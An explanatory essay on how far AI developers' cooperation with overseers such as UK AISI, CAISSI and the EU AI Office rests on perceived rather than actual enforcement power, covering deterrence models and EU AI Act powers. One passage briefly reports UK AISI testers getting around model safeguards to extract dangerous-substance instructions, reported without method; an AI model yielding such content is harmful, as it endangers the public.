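# How much AI oversight rests on perceived rather than actual enforcement power

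## What enforcement power is and who oversees AI

Enforcement power is the ability of a public body to make a company do something it would rather not do, such as hand over a document, delay a product or pay a fine. In advanced AI, the companies are the few developers, mostly American and Chinese, that build the most capable general-purpose models, the kind behind the leading chatbots. Some overseers can fine a developer or take a model off the market, while others can only ask to see the model, which developers have often allowed. How much does this cooperation depend on what overseers can actually do, and how much on what companies believe they can do?

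How long companies cooperate depends partly on whether a regulator's enforcement power is actual or only perceived. A company that obeys because it overestimates that power will obey only until it learns otherwise, and it may learn by breaking a rule and facing no consequences.

Drunk-driving law is an old and well-measured example of perceived enforcement power. *Deterrence of the Drinking Driver* (Ross, 1981) surveyed countries that adopted "Scandinavian-type" laws, which set a fixed limit on alcohol in the blood and aim to convince drivers that punishment will be likely, severe and quick. Nearly everywhere, crashes fell during the hours when people drink, especially serious crashes. The fall does not seem to have been permanent anywhere, even where the change in the law was. The pattern fitted a simple explanation: publicity around the new law raised the threat that drivers perceived,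 and they then lowered their estimate as they learned from experience how rarely the police caught anyone.

### Four things that "power" can mean

Legal power is what a law allows a body to demand, forbid or punish. Capacity is the staff, money, expertise and technical access the body has for using that power. Its enforcement record is what it has demanded, ordered or punished so far. Perceived enforcement power is what companies or the public believe it could and would do. Actual enforcement power is what it could make a company do, which depends on legal power, capacity and political backing together. Outsiders cannot see actual power directly and have to guess at it, largely from the record. This makes a new regulator hard to assess, since a strong body that has had no cause to act and a weak one that cannot act would both have an empty record.

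The national authorities under the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, show how far legal power can exceed the capacity to use it. Each member state must have a market surveillance authority, which can request documents, evaluate AI systems and impose fines. This authority is also the country's point of contact, and member states had to name it by 2 August 2025. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) reported that the European Commission's list of contact points had only eight of 27 entries in March 2026, seven months after the deadline. A missing entry does not prove that a country had nobody at work, but a power to fine is worth little while companies cannot use the Commission's list to find out who holds it.

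Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), by contrast, has technical expertise but no legal power to make a company share a model, so it relies on goodwill. It has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing leading models before their release, and has drawn strong technical staff into government at below private-sector salaries, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

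Companies can also correctly perceive a regulator as powerful when it has little or no legal power. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, interviewed a Japanese expert who said that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey". The expert's main example was government guidance on screening telecommunications suppliers on national-security grounds. The guidance named no supplier, but everyone understood which one it meant. This is one interview, and the example concerns telecoms, but it suggests that companies aren't always wrong to believe a ministry has more power than the law gives it. A ministry that buys from a company can hurt it in ways that no AI law mentions, so a company that fears this may be judging the risk quite accurately.

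### The deterrence calculation

Economists usually model the decision to obey as a comparison of costs and benefits, an approach that goes back to Gary Becker's work on crime in 1968. A company gains something by breaking a rule: a saving, or an earlier launch. Against this it sets the expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the probability that the authority will impose it. The company complies when

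believed probability × penalty > gain from breaking the rule.

Suppose a company would gain 100 by breaking a rule, and the fine is 1,000. The company thinks it has a 20% chance of being fined, but the true chance is 2%. It therefore expects a penalty of 200, twice the gain, and complies. Only 20 of that 200 reflects the regulator's actual power, and the other 180 comes from the company's mistake. If the company learned the true chance, it would break the rule and come out 80 ahead on average. To make the company comply once it knew this, the regulator would have to raise the true chance above 10%, or the legislature would have to raise the fine above 5,000.

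Of the two, the fine is much easier for legislatures to change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through a similar calculation for an Indian data-protection law, but includes the reputational loss from a penalty. Compliance costs 100 million rupees a year, the maximum fine is 2.5 billion, the reputational loss is 1 billion, and the probability that a breach occurs and the authority then detects and punishes it is 15%. The expected cost of not complying is therefore 525 million rupees, more than five times the cost of complying. At these values, any probability above about 2.9% makes compliance cheaper. Since the fine is already so large relative to the cost of complying, compliance depends on the authority's ability to detect breaches, and an authority short of resources will see non-compliance even under a well-drafted statute.

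The low threshold depends on these inputs, which are illustrative except for the statutory maximum fine. A developer that expected a violation to give it a few months' lead over its rivals might value that gain far more highly, and the probability needed to deter it would rise in proportion. A company also has to guess the probability, because it doesn't know the true one.

Research on deterrence therefore treats perceived enforcement as separate from actual enforcement. *How legal awareness shapes developers' data compliance behavior*, a study of software developers, distinguishes perceived certainty, a person's estimate of the chance that the authorities will detect and punish a violation, from perceived severity, the person's estimate of how bad the punishment would be. *Red light camera interventions for reducing traffic violations and traffic crashes*, a review of traffic cameras, distinguishes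 objective from subjective risk and reports that subjective risk is more likely to influence how people drive.

A company can also underestimate the risk of a penalty. If the company in the example thought the risk was 2% when it was really 20%, it would break the rule for a gain of 100 and face an expected penalty of 200. *Using Computer Models to Predict Prevention Policy Outcomes* describes a similar case in Stockton, California, where special police patrols raised the risk of arrest for drink-driving to nearly ten times the average. Crashes involving alcohol declined once the news media drew attention to the patrols. When the publicity faded, crashes rose again, although the real risk of arrest was still high, and by the end of the three-year programme they had returned to their earlier level. A regulator in that position pays for enforcement but gets little deterrence from it.

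The best test among these studies suggests that real firms follow the formula loosely. For *Tax Audits as Scarecrows*, Bergolo, Ceni and colleagues (2019) worked with Uruguay's tax authority, which sent letters to 20,440 small and medium-sized firms. Some firms got a plain letter, while others got the same letter with the probability of an audit in the next three years (11.7% on average) and the penalty for evasion. Adding these figures raised tax payments by about 7% over the following year. Yet a later survey found that the figures had lowered the firms' estimate of the chance of an audit, which by the formula should have made them pay less.

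The researchers varied the stated audit probability from letter to letter, and firms that read a higher probability paid no more than firms that read a lower one. In a separate group, a stated probability of 50% worked no better than one of 25%. The researchers' preferred explanation is that mentioning audits frightens people, and frightened people neglect probabilities. Fear cannot be the only reason letters from a tax office raise payments, since a letter that described the public goods lost to evasion and did not mention audits raised them by 5.1% in the first year.

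If companies respond to the mere presence of a threat, as the experiment suggests, an AI regulator that is unlikely to act can deter more than the formula predicts, and may still do so after companies learn the true probability. But the effect of the audit figures had halved by the second year and was no longer statistically significant. The firms were also small, paying an average of about $11,800 a year in tax, and their owners probably didn't ask lawyers to estimate the risk. A large AI developer can, so it will probably behave more as the formula predicts.

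### Threats and signals

A credible threat is one that the target believes the body will carry out if the target does not comply. A bluff is a threat that the body could not or would not carry out. A bluff is therefore also a credible threat for as long as the target believes it.

A costly signal is an action that shows resolve because a body without resolve would find it too expensive to take. A regulator sends such a signal when it commits a large part of its legal budget to one long case against a rich company, but not when it issues a stern press release.

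General deterrence is the effect that punishing one company has on the conduct of others, and it depends on those others hearing about the punishment. *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime*, a review of policing programmes, quotes the criminologists Zimring and Hawkins as saying that "the deterrence threat may best be viewed as a form of advertising." There are only a few frontier developers, and they all follow each other's dealings with governments, so news of a punishment should reach them easily. Deterrence should also weaken quickly if a violation goes unpunished, since the same developers would hear about that too.

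### The overseers

Four bodies, or kinds of body, matter most here.

- UK AISI, which Britain founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in February 2025, tests advanced models that companies choose to share with it.
- CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is the US government's testing body for advanced AI, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency NIST and earlier named the US AI Safety Institute and then CAISI.
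- The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models under the AI Act.
- The US state attorneys general are the chief legal officers of their states, and can take AI companies to court under state law, including the law on consumer protection.

UK AISI and CAISSI are AI safety institutes, government bodies that test and study advanced AI, usually without power to compel or punish. A regulator may run the same tests, but it also has legal authority to demand access to a model and to act on poor results. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) stated that the institute "is not a regulator", would not designate any system as safe, and would not be responsible for decisions to release one. CAISSI's mandate likewise rests on voluntary agreements with developers, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation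 and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page.

The European AI Office has actual enforcement power. According to the European Commission's *European AI Office* page, the Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, request information and measures from their providers, and apply sanctions. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, a group that includes the EU and Britain but excludes the United States and China. Eleven of them had a body that evaluates AI, but only the AI Office could act on its findings.

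The difference matters most when an institute's tests find a dangerous capability. The institute can tell the company, tell ministers or publish, but the company decides what to do. According to the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a developer that cooperates voluntarily in Britain can still launch a model without showing it to the government first, keep an incident to itself, or do nothing when public testers disagree with it about how safe the model is. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes close collaboration with developers as necessary for access to their models, but warns that it could lead an institute to serve the industry's interests and become less willing to seek stronger enforcement.

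None of these positions is fixed. In October 2026 the British government proposed a clause in its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems (Smith, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, 2026). In the United States, the change has been in political backing. *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026) reported that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to an office there, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. The arrangement gives CAISSI no new legal power, but it could change how a developer interprets the centre's requests, because the developer now has to consider who else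 might be behind them.

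## Four views of what makes AI companies cooperate

AI developers often open their models to bodies that have no power to punish them. Campaigners for a British AI regulator attribute this to goodwill, which they expect to run out when the stakes rise. British ministers attribute it to expertise that companies find useful, and have been slow to make cooperation compulsory. Other observers point out that a government can hurt a company through export controls, contracts and ordinary law, so even a polite request may carry a substantial implied threat. A fourth view attributes cooperation to reputation, holding that companies obey an agency they believe is serious and form that belief largely from its first cases.

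### Goodwill that companies can withdraw

In July 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, argued against relying on goodwill. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), Ada found that UK AISI has world-class technical capacity but depends on voluntary cooperation and is disconnected from regulatory action. Britain can therefore identify a risk but be unable to prevent it. Ada wants a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models for testing, set conditions for their public release and intervene when it identifies harm.

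A year earlier, Ada had asked ministers to settle who decides what "safe AI" means, how the government could know that a system is safe to deploy, and what powers regulators would have to intervene. MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025) reported that Ada compared AI with aviation and pharmaceuticals, where a manufacturer has to satisfy a regulator before it can sell.

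Ritchie gives the fullest account of why goodwill might run out in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, an appeal to a Labour government under Andy Burnham. Companies currently benefit from sharing their models because UK AISI finds flaws in them for free. As models grow more dangerous, companies may have less reason to share them. A warning from the institute about a new risk could expose a company to negligence claims, so the company might prefer not to know. A voluntary regime could work well for years and then "fail when we need it most". Ritchie compares UK AISI to an excellent fire alarm in a building that still needs sprinklers and fire exits.

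Ritchie proposes enforcing promises that most frontier developers have already made. Under voluntary principles agreed in Seoul, they committed to identifying and managing risks, testing models before release and telling governments how they had done so. ControlAI, a campaign group, would instead make UK AISI the regulator, with authority to enforce safety standards.

Critics in Parliament have cited cases in which testing did not stop a harm or a release. Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2026) records the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds telling the Commons in May that UK AISI's testing did not prevent Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing over 3 million sexualised images. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records a member of the House of Lords saying in June that UK AISI had found ways around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and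 Mythos models before their launch. The peer said that some of these could have let a user extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic released the models anyway. The peer concluded that voluntary cooperation is "wholly insufficient at this level of capability".

By November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had listed ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. They include the lack of guaranteed access and disclosure, of independent checks on companies' safety claims, and of any power to halt a model's deployment. The committee's proposals included a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

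Cooperation based on goodwill can also fail for reasons outside a company's control. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a report that in September the White House asked the leading developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. UK AISI regained access after 17 days, but they conclude that it can no longer take access for granted. They recommend that the institute rely less on early access by helping to build a British industry of independent AI testers and by deepening its own research. They do not recommend compelling companies to provide access.

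Even under a statute, regulators still depend on what companies choose to reveal. According to an open letter to European leaders, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the most demanding duties under the EU's AI rules rest on providers' own declarations. The signatories, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, for instance on how much computing power a developer has used.

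### Expertise that companies want

Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, defended voluntary access at a parliamentary hearing on 8 July 2026 (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). He said that, as far as he knew, no country outside the United States gets access to models before release because a statute requires it. He also said that Britain is the only country outside the United States with such access to the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, though none of these companies is incorporated or trains its models in Britain. (He was presumably counting Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, with its American parent.) He credited Britain's progress to "state capacity", meaning skilled people who work with the companies, and asked what reason there was to switch to another mechanism.

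Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, pressed Narayan on how good the access was. Maynard said UK AISI had been unable to verify that the final configuration of the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked, and had only interim results from a compressed testing period for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Narayan disputed that the institute had failed to evaluate the models and offered the committee more detail. He agreed that Britain could not stop their release, but said it could not stop capable Chinese models either, many of which anyone can download. In his view, Britain has to prepare for dangerous models as well as test them, and early testing helps it prepare because UK AISI passes what it learns to the security agencies that protect critical infrastructure.

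Narayan called Britain's access "very tenuous" and did not rule out giving it a statutory basis at some point. He argued that Britain already has the outcome it wants, so anyone proposing a new mechanism must show that it would preserve that outcome.

Companies get something in return for cooperating. Government testers can draw on national-security information that developers lack. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, UK AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed all of them. In *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the institute describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as a way both to inform governments about risks and to help developers secure their systems. Recruiting from Google DeepMind and other leading developers helped the institute win their trust, according to CEPA's *Britain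 Sets AI Safety Standards*, whose author held a Google public policy fellowship at that think tank. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, credits its success to early political will, freedom to operate, funding and talent.

Compulsion could make companies more guarded. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a June 2026 commentary from a British defence think tank, says that the European AI Office may request access to models but that developers are reluctant "because it is a regulator". The commentary makes the point in one sentence and doesn't name a developer. A plausible reason for the reluctance is that a company that shows UK AISI a flaw gets help fixing it, whereas the AI Office could use the same flaw as evidence for a fine. A company under compulsion may therefore hand over only what the law requires.

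Ritchie considers this a serious objection and proposes keeping UK AISI and the new regulator separate, with strict limits on what they may share. Ritchie says that financial services solved a similar problem decades ago, and that companies already trust UK AISI not to pass their confidences to the competition and communications regulators. The separation might take some care to maintain. In other evidence to the UK Parliament, Narayan said that the institute often speaks to Ofcom, the communications regulator, to help it use its powers well. Those conversations need not involve any company's secrets, but they may still make some companies nervous.

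A developer could also respond to new rules by keeping its products out of the country. Smith, who opposes the British government's proposed inspection powers, argues that Britain depends on American and Chinese models and that regulatory friction already delays them. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. The government's position has moved since Narayan gave evidence in July, and its proposal would let ministers impose sanctions on developers that refuse to comply.

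### Hard power outside AI law

A RUSI commentary describes the United States as having much more power over its AI developers than its AI laws alone suggest. On 2 June 2026 the White House issued an executive order that provides for a "voluntary" government preview of advanced models above a classified threshold, before any other outside partner sees them. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, which suspended two models for all customers as a result. The commentary calls this a reminder that "what is offered voluntarily can also be commanded".

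Government purchasing gives Washington a second way to put pressure on AI companies. The government designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute with the Defense Department over the use of the company's models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Anthropic sued. A company in that position has little leverage to refuse the next voluntary request. Purchasing also offers rewards. Contracts with the national-security agencies can be lucrative, and a company named as a trusted government partner may gain an advantage over its rivals. A developer might therefore agree to a preview it dislikes without anyone threatening it. The White House's September request about UK AISI fits the same pattern.

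This case also rests on general law, such as the consumer-protection statutes that American state attorneys general use. In Britain the government relies on sector regulators, who oversee AI where people use it, and Narayan confirmed that organisations deploying AI remain legally accountable for discriminatory results. Those who want an AI regulator object that such law often falls on the business that uses a model, while only the developer can change how the model behaves. Ritchie would rather ask a few developers once to make their models resistant to misuse than ask thousands of their customers to do it.

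Hard power is also very unevenly spread. When Washington cut foreign users off from Anthropic's models, Ritchie writes, Britain had no say, no recourse and no equivalent power to respond with. Although Narayan, the minister, attributes Britain's access to its expertise, he told the committee that he wants the country to acquire more leverage, first by securing enough chips and diversifying suppliers, then by building selected technologies at home.

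RUSI's commentary accepts that governments have this power but raises concerns about how they use it. The AI Office can demand access under a published law, but nobody outside the US government can see the criteria for its preview. Without a shared standard, each developer negotiates alone, and a government can more easily shape what that developer sells. Someone might share RUSI's estimate of American power and still want an AI law to constrain the government as well as the companies.

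### Reputation and first cases

The AI Office gained its powers to compel providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), published that May in the online journal Lawfare, argued that the office's choices over the first months would determine how much companies spent on compliance "for years to come". Christoph called those months the credibility window.

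He thinks much depends on how the office treats its Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook that most large developers signed and Meta did not. The office could ask every signatory at the outset to show how it was keeping its commitments, which would make supervision routine and expose gaps before they became accepted practice. If it waited for something to go wrong, companies would expect it to keep doing so. The Commission has also said that it will trust signatories more and send other companies more requests for information. If the office visibly does this, staying outside the code will be a disadvantage.

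Christoph gives similar weight to the office's first negotiations. The law allows the office to hold a "structured dialogue" with a provider about a risk. If the provider offers commitments, the Commission can make them legally binding. Binding commitments would show that the system can produce results without years of litigation. If the talks produced only vague assurances, providers would "draw the obvious conclusion about the office's appetite for confrontation".

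Christoph doesn't think the office has to begin with fines. Under the EU's platform law, the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened cases against large companies within months and fined nobody in the first year, yet he believes the companies took their duties more seriously as a result. The open letter that Uuk summarises calls for a more forceful approach, in which the Commission follows its requests for information with its full range of powers, up to fines and removal of a model from the market.

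A new regulator's first cases could strongly affect whether companies comply. Suppose companies guess that the regulator punishes half of all violations, and give this guess the weight of two past cases, one punished and one ignored. If the regulator then ignores the first two real violations, the companies' estimate falls from 50% to 25%, or one punishment in four cases. For a violation worth 100 to the company and a fine of 300, the expected penalty drops from 150 to 75, so breaking the rule becomes profitable. If an older regulator had punished 50 of 100 violations and then ignored two more, the estimate would fall only to 49%.

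The political scientist Daniel Carpenter developed the scholarly version of the argument in *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines. Carpenter traces much of the agency's power to its reputation for technical skill and fair procedure, as well as toughness, among audiences including drug companies, doctors, scientists, Congress and the public. That reputation was shaped by the case of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had declined to approve the drug, and in 1962 Congress strengthened the agency's powers over new drugs. Such a reputation can add to an agency's legal power as well as help it use the power it already has.

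### Where the views combine and conflict

Several of these explanations can be true at once. UK AISI has no legal power, but it has the kind of reputation for technical skill that Carpenter describes, and Narayan's case depends on that reputation. UK AISI can still lose its access if a foreign government with more leverage over the same companies asks them to end it. Ritchie's proposal would keep UK AISI's voluntary relationships and add a regulator alongside them.

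The views conflict most over how a regulator should behave early on. If Christoph is right, the AI Office should use its powers promptly, since companies will otherwise take them less seriously. But if companies withhold access because they fear punishment, each use of those powers could make them less forthcoming. A demand for documents could therefore raise the office's credibility while reducing what it learns beyond those documents.

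People also disagree about what a power to block a model would achieve. Narayan thinks blocking is barely practicable when capable Chinese models circulate freely. Ritchie concedes that a national ban cannot keep out a pandemic that someone started elsewhere with a model's help, but argues that Britain can block a model that is too easily drawn into sexual conversations with children.

The explanations also differ in how much cooperation depends on companies misjudging enforcement power. If companies cooperate out of goodwill or for free expertise, they may already know that UK AISI cannot punish them, and learning more about its powers would not change their behavior. If they cooperate because the US government can cut off their markets or contracts, their fear may be accurate. Cooperation depends on a mistaken belief only when a new regulator's reputation exceeds its capacity, and the regulator's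 first cases could either close that gap or expose it.

Four factual questions divide the holders of these views.

- What can each overseer actually make a company do? Campaigners for a British regulator think existing powers too weak or too narrow, while those who stress hard power think that the US government, at least, already has plenty.
- What do companies believe overseers can and would do? Cooperation with UK AISI might reflect the value of its advice, or an expectation that refusal would bring legislation.
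- Does a threat change conduct if nobody has carried it out? Christoph thinks visible use of investigative powers can be enough for a time, whereas the open letter's signatories want the Commission to be ready to go as far as fines and withdrawal.
- How long does the effect last? Ritchie expects voluntary cooperation to weaken as models become more dangerous, and Christoph expects companies to lower their estimate of a regulator that hesitates. Narayan's case needs UK AISI's expertise to remain worth having for as long as Britain has no statute to fall back on.

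## What each body can legally compel

Outside China, the European Commission has the strongest legal powers over developers of advanced AI. It can demand their documents, test their models, order a model off the EU market and fine the developer a share of its worldwide turnover. UK AISI and CAISI can do none of this without the developer's consent. Several American states and Asian countries have laws that fall in between. Most of these laws require developers to report or disclose information, with small penalties if they don't.

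### Documents and model access in the EU

The Commission's powers are for enforcing duties that developers have had since August 2025. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If the model carries "systemic risk", the AI Act's category for the most capable models, the provider must also evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. The law presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10^25 computing operations, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that runs a guide to the Act. Providers of free and open-source models need only adopt the copyright policy and publish the training summary, unless the model carries systemic risk. None of these rules requires a developer to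 get a licence before release.

The duties apply to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever its headquarters are. A developer can therefore keep a model mostly out of the Commission's reach by not offering it in the EU. The institute thinks the rules may still apply if another company builds that model into a product and sells the product there, but nobody has tested this.

Under *Article 91* of the Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the Commission may request the documentation a provider must keep and any other information needed to assess compliance, and the provider "shall supply" it. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline, and the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. A provider's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for what they send.

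Article 92 allows the AI Office to test a model itself, after consulting the board that represents the member states. If the aim is to check compliance, the office may test only where the provider's information was insufficient. A provider could therefore contest a compliance test by arguing that its information was sufficient. That argument would not help in a systemic-risk investigation, where the article sets no such condition.

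Outsiders can prompt the Commission to act. National authorities may ask it to use its powers, and a business that builds on a model may file a complaint against the model's provider. A scientific panel of independent experts can also vote, by simple majority, to send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model. The office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers.

The *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) determines how much access a provider must give. The European Commission adopted it on 20 July, and it took effect on 10 August, eight days after the powers themselves did. The Commission can ask for a model's source code and its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone would need to run a copy. It can also ask to enter the infrastructure that hosts the model, and to inspect and change the system's state while testers interact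 with it. The Commission's access may include every level that the provider's own employees have.

The provider must also remove technical constraints that would materially impede the test. The Commission may require the provider to switch off logging so that it cannot see what the testers try. If the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider their contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. The provider being evaluated may object to an expert who does not meet the Act's criteria.

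### Stopping a release in the EU

Article 93 allows the Commission to request three kinds of measure. A provider may have to comply with its obligations, reduce a systemic risk found in an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If that dialogue ends in binding commitments from the provider of a systemic-risk model, the Commission can close the matter.

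A provider that ignores the request can be fined, so the power is stronger than the verb "request" suggests. But unlike Article 91, which explicitly obliges providers to supply documents, the article does not explicitly oblige them to comply. The Future of Life Institute derives the obligation from a broader duty, elsewhere in the Act, to cooperate with the Commission. That reading seems sensible, since the fine would make little sense if providers had no duty to comply.

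Regulation 2026/1755 lets the Commission act faster in urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. The Commission may then order interim measures before it opens proceedings. These include preventing a provider from making a model available on the market, which is the closest the EU comes to an emergency power to block a new model. The Commission needs only a *prima facie* finding of an infringement, meaning evidence that would establish one if nobody rebutted it.

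A developer might challenge the power to block a release in court. Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 do not mention interim measures, and the Commission adopted the regulation under clauses that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine. EU implementing rules may fill in the details of a law but may not add to it, and a developer could argue that blocking a release is more than a detail. The Commission could reply that proceedings about a dangerous model would be pointless if the harm came first. The power is written into the regulation, but until a court decides, it is uncertain how far a developer could resist it.

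Even an order that stands has limits. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can easily withdraw it by shutting off European customers, but a recall cannot retrieve weights that people have already downloaded.

### Fines in the EU

Under *Article 101*, the Commission may fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently. There are four grounds:

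- breaking the relevant provisions of the Act
- failing to comply with a request for documents or information, or answering it with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information
- failing to comply with a measure requested under Article 93
- failing to give access to a model for an evaluation

The same ceiling applies to all four. Article 101 has no lower tier for a provider that refuses information or access, although Christoph gives one of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. That figure probably comes from Article 99, which sets fines for other parts of the Act. The law firm Steptoe's guide, *EU AI Act Decoded*, lists the 1% tier under Article 99 for giving misleading information to national authorities or to the bodies that certify AI systems.

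If a company could be fined at most 1% of turnover for refusing to hand over a document, but up to 3% for the violation recorded in it, it might save money by refusing. With a single ceiling for both fines, refusing risks as large a fine as the violation itself.

The €15 million alternative matters for smaller developers. It exceeds 3 per cent of turnover for any company with turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with hardly any revenue could in principle face a fine larger than its annual income. The fine must still be proportionate, and the Commission has to consider how grave the infringement was, how long it lasted and any commitments the provider made under a code of practice.

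Christoph compares the 3% maximum with higher ones in other EU laws, 6% under the Digital Services Act and 4% under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. He adds that the Commission itself fines AI model providers, whereas national authorities enforce privacy law and some of them are short of resources. The AI fines could therefore deter more than the privacy fines, despite the lower maximum, if the Commission is more likely to impose them.

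Article 101 may also be weak against a company that keeps refusing to comply. Its passage on calculating the amount mentions a "periodic penalty payment", which builds up for as long as a company disobeys, but the paragraph that creates the power to punish provides only for fines. On that wording, the Commission can impose a lump sum, and perhaps another for a new infringement, but has no clear power to charge by the day.

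Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages plus annexes. The provider also receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with business secrets removed. A limited number of its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the whole unredacted file in confidence. The provider can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. These safeguards slow down fines but also make them harder to overturn.

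The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine, so a developer that hears nothing for two years can't infer that it has escaped one. Any formal step, even an invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten years plus any time the case spends in court. For a violation that ended on 1 September 2026, the Commission would have until September 2031 if it took no formal steps, and potentially until September 2036 if it kept taking them.

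Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, under the transitional rule in *Article 111*, reproduced by activeMind.legal. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises companies to identify which of their models this covers and document their reasoning. Developers have replaced most of their leading models since the cut-off, so the delay mainly protects models no longer at the frontier.

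In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where talking is not sufficient. It says that "in one important way, nothing changes in August", but developers now have those discussions knowing that the Commission can compel them if they hold back.

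### Britain's missing bill

UK AISI has no statutory powers, and the government did not announce a general AI bill in 2026. The law firm Osborne Clarke reports in *Regulatory Outlook* that the King's Speech of 13 May, which set out 37 bills for the parliamentary session, mentioned no plans for further AI regulation. One of the bills would temporarily relax existing rules so that businesses could test new products, including AI.

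The nearest thing to an AI bill is the clause the government tabled in October for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The Cabinet Office had announced a wider set of security measures that month in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The clause Smith describes would apply worldwide, so it could cover developers that the EU's rules miss because they have placed nothing on the EU market.

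The clause was still a proposal when Smith wrote about it on 24 October. The gaps the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed on 18 November still included access to models, the power to stop a model, and controls on how developers train models and use them internally before release. If Parliament passed the clause as Smith describes it, Britain would go from having no power to compel a frontier developer to having some of the broadest inspection powers anywhere.

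### What Executive Order 14409 asks of companies

The US federal government's plan for examining new AI models depends on companies agreeing to take part. The plan is set out in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. An executive order instructs government agencies and cannot by itself create a penalty for a private company that declines to help them.

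The order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to do two things within 60 days. They had to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could

- ask the government whether a model it is developing is above the threshold
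- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners"
- help the government choose those partners, which would get early access in order to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure

The 30 days are a maximum, and the order sets no minimum, so a participating developer could perhaps offer a much shorter preview. The 30-day period also ends when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, which may be well before the public launch. Since the threshold concerns cyber capabilities, a model that was dangerous only because it could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify.

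Nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warned of gaps if major developers decline to participate, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It added that participating companies may face more probing questions about how they build and test their models.

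Outsiders will struggle to tell how the arrangement works. On 4 August, three days after the deadline for the framework, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft met officials in Washington to review a draft. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House planned to show the details only to a select group of companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models exceed it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It recommends that federally funded research centres check the assessments. A developer that disagrees with its designation has no published standard to cite, though it can decline to take part.

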